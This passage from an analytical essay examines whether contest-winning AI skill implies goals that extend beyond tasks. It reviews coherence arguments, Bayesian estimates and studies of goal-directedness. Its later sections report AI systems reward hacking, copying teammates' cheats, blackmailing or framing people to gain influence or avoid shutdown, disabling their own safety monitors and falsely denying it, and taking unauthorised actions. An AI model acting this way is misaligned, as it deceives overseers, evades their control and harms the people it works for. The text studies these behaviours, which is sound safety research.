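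That is a good reason not to assume that contest training leaves a model with only contest skills. But the example concerns an ability, and a model can gain an ability without gaining a new aim. Soares's example of birth control is closer to what the argument requires, because it involves wants that continued after conditions changed. But evolution gave people strong wants, such as hunger, that operated all day in every kind of situation. A model that has practised separate problems, each with its own target, has had much less opportunity to develop a want that applies to all of them. The closest it comes may be a want for high scores or approval, which are common to every training problem. Such a want could matter a great deal outside contests, but we can't tell from a medal whether a model has it.

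### Coherence arguments

Another argument for the link between skill and goals starts from consistency. Suppose an agent trades five oranges for two apples, then trades the two apples for four oranges. It has lost an orange and gained nothing. Theorems in decision theory show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, which means assigning a number to every outcome and choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted average. According to this argument, highly capable systems would avoid needless losses, so they will act like agents with goals.

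Shah objected that this conclusion is much weaker than it sounds. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out his reasoning. Coherence arguments don't exclude any behaviour, so they are consistent with behaviour that isn't goal-directed, and therefore can't imply goal-directedness. A simple construction shows why. Let *h*\* be everything a system actually did, from start to finish, and define a utility function over possible histories *h*:

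*u*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\*, and 0 otherwise

A utility function can assign the highest possible utility to whatever the system actually did. Such a function exists for a model that answers six olympiad problems and stops, and for one that acts at random. Even the agent that lost an orange maximises such a function if utility depends on the whole history of trades and not just on the fruit it ends up with.

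Ronny Fernandez accepts in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that Shah's argument is technically sound, but says it leaves out an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore a connection is to assume that the agent cares about something simple, such as how much fruit it has, because its trades then show whether it is pursuing that aim efficiently. But this assumes the agent already has a goal, so it can't show that skill produces goals.

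Grace defends a weaker version, in which coherence pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour. A system that already has some aims has a reason to correct inconsistencies that make it worse at achieving them, and could become more strongly goal-directed over time. This seems right, and could matter for agents that can change their own instructions or help to train their successors. It would have less effect on a model that starts each task afresh with a new target, because a model needs a lasting aim before it has a reason to correct itself.

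The medals do show another kind of coherence. Yudkowsky pointed out in the dialogue that it's remarkable for a long chain of reasoning about arithmetic to end in a statement that is still true and still about numbers. A complete olympiad proof has this property, and producing one takes great skill. But a system can make consistent statements about numbers without having consistent preferences about the world, or any preferences at all.

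### Services with limited tasks

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions the view of AI that the argument assumes. In the report *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he writes that studies of superintelligence usually imagine an AI as the mind of a rational agent with a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposes looking instead at how people actually develop and use AI. In an EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described AI systems as performing services, each in "bounded time with bounded resources".

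On this view, general intelligence could belong to a flexible collection of services rather than to one agent, so general skill would not require a single set of goals. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* extends the idea to large language models and includes services that carry out AI research and development. Drexler returned to the subject in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), where he argues that our intuitions about intelligence come from biologically evolved minds, and that AI developed differently.

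OpenAI's ICPC entry fits his description well. Its two models divided the work and solved every problem without needing a goal that lasted beyond the five-hour contest.

It's less clear that all valuable work will stay like this, because some jobs don't divide neatly into separate services. Each part depends on an understanding of the rest. A company that wants an AI to run a project for a year may prefer one agent that remembers its aims and adapts to new circumstances. Developers could then train AIs to pursue broader goals for longer, because customers would pay for it. In that case goal-directedness would come from what companies chose to build, and not automatically from skill at solving problems.

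*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives three reasons to expect superhuman AI to be goal-directed: this economic value, the possibility that training produces goal-directed systems unintentionally, and the possibility that coherence makes systems more goal-directed. These reasons may not all support the same conclusion. A customer might pay for an agent that is still task-bound, such as one that works on a single project for a year and then stops. Accidents in training might produce a weak preference that rarely affects anything. Coherence could strengthen only a preference the system already had. Anyone combining the three into a strong case would have to show that they all lead to the same kind of goal-directedness, and to enough of it to matter.

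### What the medals can tell us, in numbers

A short calculation shows how much the medals should change our minds. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose we know that a system has general skill but not whether it has wide goals, meaning goals that extend beyond its tasks. Before the contests, we think there is a 20% chance that it has them, so the odds are 1 to 4. Bayes' rule says how to update those odds:

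new odds = old odds × *P*(medals, given wide goals) / *P*(medals, given no wide goals)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a skilled system has a 60% chance of winning the medals whether or not it has wide goals, the ratio is 0.6/0.6, or 1. The odds therefore stay at 1 to 4, so the medals aren't evidence for either possibility.

The ratio might not be exactly 1, because wide goals could make a system more persistent or distract it from the contest. A moderate effect in either direction would change the probability of wide goals only slightly. If wide goals raised the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the ratio would be 1.2 and the probability of wide goals would rise from 20% to about 23%. If they lowered the chance of winning from 60% to 50%, the probability of wide goals would fall from 20% to about 17%.

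We don't know that the system has general skill, because its medals could come from separate training in each subject. The next table includes that possibility, with the illustrative assumption that separate training would be half as likely as general skill to produce the medals.

| Possibility | Before the medals | Chance of winning the medals | After the medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill with wide goals | 10% | 60% | 13% |
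| General skill without wide goals | 40% | 60% | 53% |
| Separately trained skills, no wide goals | 50% | 30% | 33% |

The medals raise the probability of wide goals from 10% to 13%, because they make general skill more likely. But general skill without wide goals is still four times as likely as general skill with them. The increase also depends on the assumption that separate training would have a 30% chance of winning the medals. If that chance were 60%, the same as with general skill, none of the probabilities would change. The 60% figure may be closer to the truth, given how many models reached gold after direct practice in each subject.

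Other observations could be far more informative. Suppose a tester gives a skilled system many unrelated tasks and finds that it keeps working towards the same outcome, which is not part of any task. If systems with wide goals would do this 30% of the time and systems without them 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 30, and the finding raises a 20% probability of wide goals to 88%. If the tester finds no such pattern, the probability falls only to about 15%, because the test would miss 70% of systems with wide goals.

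## Tests of whether goal pursuit spreads beyond the training tasks

Contest scores measure ability, but goals concern what a system tends to do, which researchers have begun to measure separately. Some compare a model's effort with its ability, while others teach a model a behaviour in one setting and check whether it appears elsewhere. None of these studies tested OpenAI's IMO model, its experimental ICPC model or Google's contest versions of Gemini. One study included GPT-5, which wrote eleven of OpenAI's twelve ICPC solutions.

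A behaviour can spread to new tasks without any goal behind it. Suppose an agent cheats on a programming test and later, in an unrelated job, invents a figure for a sales report. Its habit has spread, but the two acts don't serve a common outcome, which general goal-directedness would require them to do.

### Effort compared with ability

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their definition is narrower than general goal-directedness because the goal comes from the prompt.

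The tasks take place in a text simulation with blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. Averaging *n* readings divides the typical error by √*n*, so for a 10 cm block it falls from about 1 cm with one reading to 0.5 cm with four.

To estimate how well a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first gave it the simpler job of finding one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size on every block and stacked the two that seemed tallest. The measure is:

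goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

For example, three blocks might be 10, 8 and 6 cm high. The possible two-block towers are 18, 16 and 14 cm, so random choices average 16 cm. If the simulation gives 17.8 cm for a model but its real towers average 16.9 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.9 − 16)/(17.8 − 16), or 0.5. A second model might measure too badly to average more than 16.8 cm. If it reaches that average, it scores 1, although its towers are shorter on average than the first model's.

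Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got readings of 10.17 and 10.29 cm for two of them, too close to tell apart. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

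The length of the larger task doesn't seem to be the main reason. When the researchers led Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks of measuring, planning and building. Except for the Gemini models, it was also similar in a separate test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the stable property is effort on whatever the prompt asks for, which is task-bound goal pursuit. All the tasks used blocks, so the study can't show whether a model that works hard on towers would work equally hard on a legal document. Even within the tower task, effort depended partly on the prompt. Gemini 2.0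 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer didn't matter.

The study also left out reasoning models, because they often invented the simulation's replies instead of waiting for them. It measured only the pursuit of goals given in the prompt, so a model pursuing a strong aim of its own could score low. An experiment more relevant to the contest question would apply the measure to one reasoning model before and after contest training. A higher score afterward would show that the training had increased effort as well as skill, though only effort on assigned goals.

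### Persistence, drift and a useless key

Later studies suggest that models often struggle to keep to one assigned goal, let alone carry it into other tasks. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of valid items and keep going until an outside program confirmed the count. Agents could take many sensible steps and still submit duplicates or stop too soon. In some settings, agents with standard scaffolds (the code around the model) completed none of the tasks, while agents with a scaffold that tracked the remaining work completed 25–50%. Much of a working agent's persistence can therefore come from its scaffold.

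A model can also persist too much. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared models with people in a game where players could keep their current goal or switch to another. GPT-5 completed 36.7 goals on average, slightly fewer than the human average of 38.6. It played without the second model that had selected its programs at the ICPC. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each. This kind of persistence may be a reluctance to change course, and it is weak evidence about whether a model would keep the same goal in a different game.

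*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured how far agents strayed from an assigned goal when the environment offered a competing one, or after they had pursued a different goal as a means to an end. In the second case, an agent might have to raise money to pay for cutting a company's emissions, then keep raising money when it should be spending it. From outside, this could look like a lasting desire for money. All the agents drifted more in long tasks that demanded adaptation and put them under pressure, and the researchers found evidence that the cause was partly pattern-matching. The further an agent got into a long text, the more it tended to continue whatever it had been doing, out of habit rather than because it had a new goal.

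*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer agents were better at keeping an assigned goal under pressure, but often drifted from it when their context included the work of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

An agent may do the right thing without attending much to its goal. If it is holding a book near an empty shelf, it might put the book there because of what it sees, whether or not the task calls for it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports that agents gradually attended less to the words describing the task as training progressed. Training on many similar tasks could therefore raise an agent's success rate while making its actions depend less on its stated goal.

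Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar effect in a maze. They tested gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of the open-weight model that reached gold level on the 2025 IOI tasks. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. This is good evidence that the model pursued a goal within the task and used a subgoal to reach it.

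The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67% of runs. It may have learned that keys are usually worth collecting in stories and games. That is a simpler explanation than a goal of collecting keys, which these runs alone might suggest.

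Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, which are small programs that read information from the model's internal activity. With these, they recovered a rough map of the maze, including the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such probes could eventually help distinguish a goal from a habit, because a goal-directed system should represent the outcome it is working towards. But the prompt had given the model this goal, so the probes detected an assigned goal rather than one of the model's own.

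### When training rewards cheating

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can teach a model reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a fault in the check instead of doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in programming exercises also misbehaved much more widely, for example by sabotaging safety research.

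In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main effect in Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests and hints about ways to cheat, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for passing. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time. They then tested it in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system to monitor it. In another, it was a trading assistant that could expand its own role by framing a colleague.

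Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved clearly more often, while models from runs where cheating never became common did not. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of the exercises without the faults, and these models did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This control is the closest match to contest training without such faults, and it suggests that reinforcement learning on programming doesn't by itself make a model misbehave elsewhere. However, the training lasted only 24 steps, and a developer's would last far longer.

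The spread also depended on how the training prompt presented cheating. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved in other situations about as little as models that had never cheated. This suggests that the model learned something about what kind of character it was playing, since cheating fits a character who also blackmails people only when it breaks the rules. If the model had simply learned to pursue high scores or influence by any means, one sentence of permission shouldn't have made so much difference. Such prompts may not reliably prevent the spread, since Jose and Stastny cite another group's replication in which the same kind of prompt had no measurable benefit.

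The researchers also tried to prevent the spread by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably and defended that view in debates. But when it then learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on the combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor way to predict how later training will change it.

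These results show a disposition spreading well beyond the tasks that produced it. They come closer to demonstrating goals held across situations than any of the block or maze experiments, because the blackmail and trading scenarios both offered the model more freedom or influence. But each scenario put that opportunity directly in front of the model. If influence were a lasting goal, the model would pursue it in ordinary jobs too, and we would need to see that before concluding that one aim lay behind all the misbehaviour.

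### Cheating that agents copy from each other

A habit can also spread without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on programming problems in which one test was wrong. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Passing required cheating, which the instructions forbade.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. Most of these figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but other OpenAI models and two open-weight models also cheated more after seeing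 an accepted cheat.

Vaid tested whether the habit would carry over by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. In some cases the same agent continued in the same conversation, and in others a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

| Share that cheated on the second problem | First agent saw an accepted cheat | First agent saw an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 70% | 32% |
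| Fresh agent with notes | 39% | 32% |

The carry-over was large within a conversation and nearly disappeared when a new agent took over. The model's weights were identical throughout, so the habit came from the text the agent was reading. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The networks never labelled a cheat as accepted, which may be why the cheating didn't last.

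The habit of cheating spreads, but it is fairly shallow. A goal held across situations should persist in a new conversation, or at least return when there is another opportunity to pursue it. The second problem was also a programming exercise with a faulty test, so the agents that cheated again did so in a fairly similar situation.

The models also behaved differently from one another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A strong model can evidently solve hard programming problems without trying to pass every test by any means available. This may not be true in every setting or of every Claude model, since Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

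### Agents that go too far in ordinary work

Incidents in real work are harder to interpret, because nobody designed them to distinguish between explanations. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened internal safety monitoring during coding jobs. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told its user that it had not weakened them.

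OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent follows its task too zealously, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

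An over-persistent agent would weaken monitoring only when this seemed to help with the job, whereas an agent that wanted to avoid being watched would do it even when the job gave no reason to, and probably in many kinds of job. In both incidents, the agent connected its actions to an instruction or to the work in hand, which favours over-persistence. The false denial fits that explanation less well, because it did nothing to complete the task. It could be concealment, or the kind of mistaken report that language models often give about their own work. OpenAI said it was developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring, and these could be much more informative than two incidents.

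In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests, while running without some of their usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". If that is right, the incidents are serious examples of goal pursuit tied to a particular task.

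### Dispositions that stay narrow

Attempts to train good behaviour show that what a model learns in one setting often doesn't appear in others, although the cheating experiments might suggest that it always does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a known fault in older Claude models, which sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas where this would help them achieve a goal or avoid shutdown.

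Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the AI behaves well, reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not bring a similar improvement on separate audits of other kinds of misbehaviour, so the model had mostly learned how to act in one kind of scenario.

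Examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice worked much better. They differ greatly from the test, in which the model itself has to act, but they achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text and also produced the best result on the broader audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), together with stories about well-behaved AIs, also cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

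A disposition can spread from giving advice to taking action, but fail to spread from one set of dilemmas to a broader range of misconduct. The similarity between the tasks doesn't predict very well whether it will spread. Kutasov and colleagues think the reasons behind an action matter more than the action itself. Their evidence supports this, though they acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. The disposition that spread was a set of standards for choosing between actions, not a single outcome that the model pursued everywhere.

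The researchers also considered whether the blackmail came from Claude's training in capabilities such as programming, and rejected that explanation. They attribute it to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and rarely showed the model using tools. In their view, Claude therefore relied on what it had learned from its initial training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character.

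This explanation is plausible, but the evidence against capability training as a cause is weaker than it first appears. Part of that evidence is that misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, but the exercises used in that experiment were designed to make the model harmless. Training only on mathematics and programming would have been a better test. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating.

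Later experience at Anthropic has been mixed. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the team's judgement rather than the result of a controlled experiment, and because the team investigates such failures, it may see them more often than successes. But it counts against the idea that training a model on one kind of task will automatically give it a single set of aims for all the others.

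Lindsey also notes that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so researchers who look for such aims in a model's written reasoning may miss some. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is putting more work into reading models' internal activity directly.
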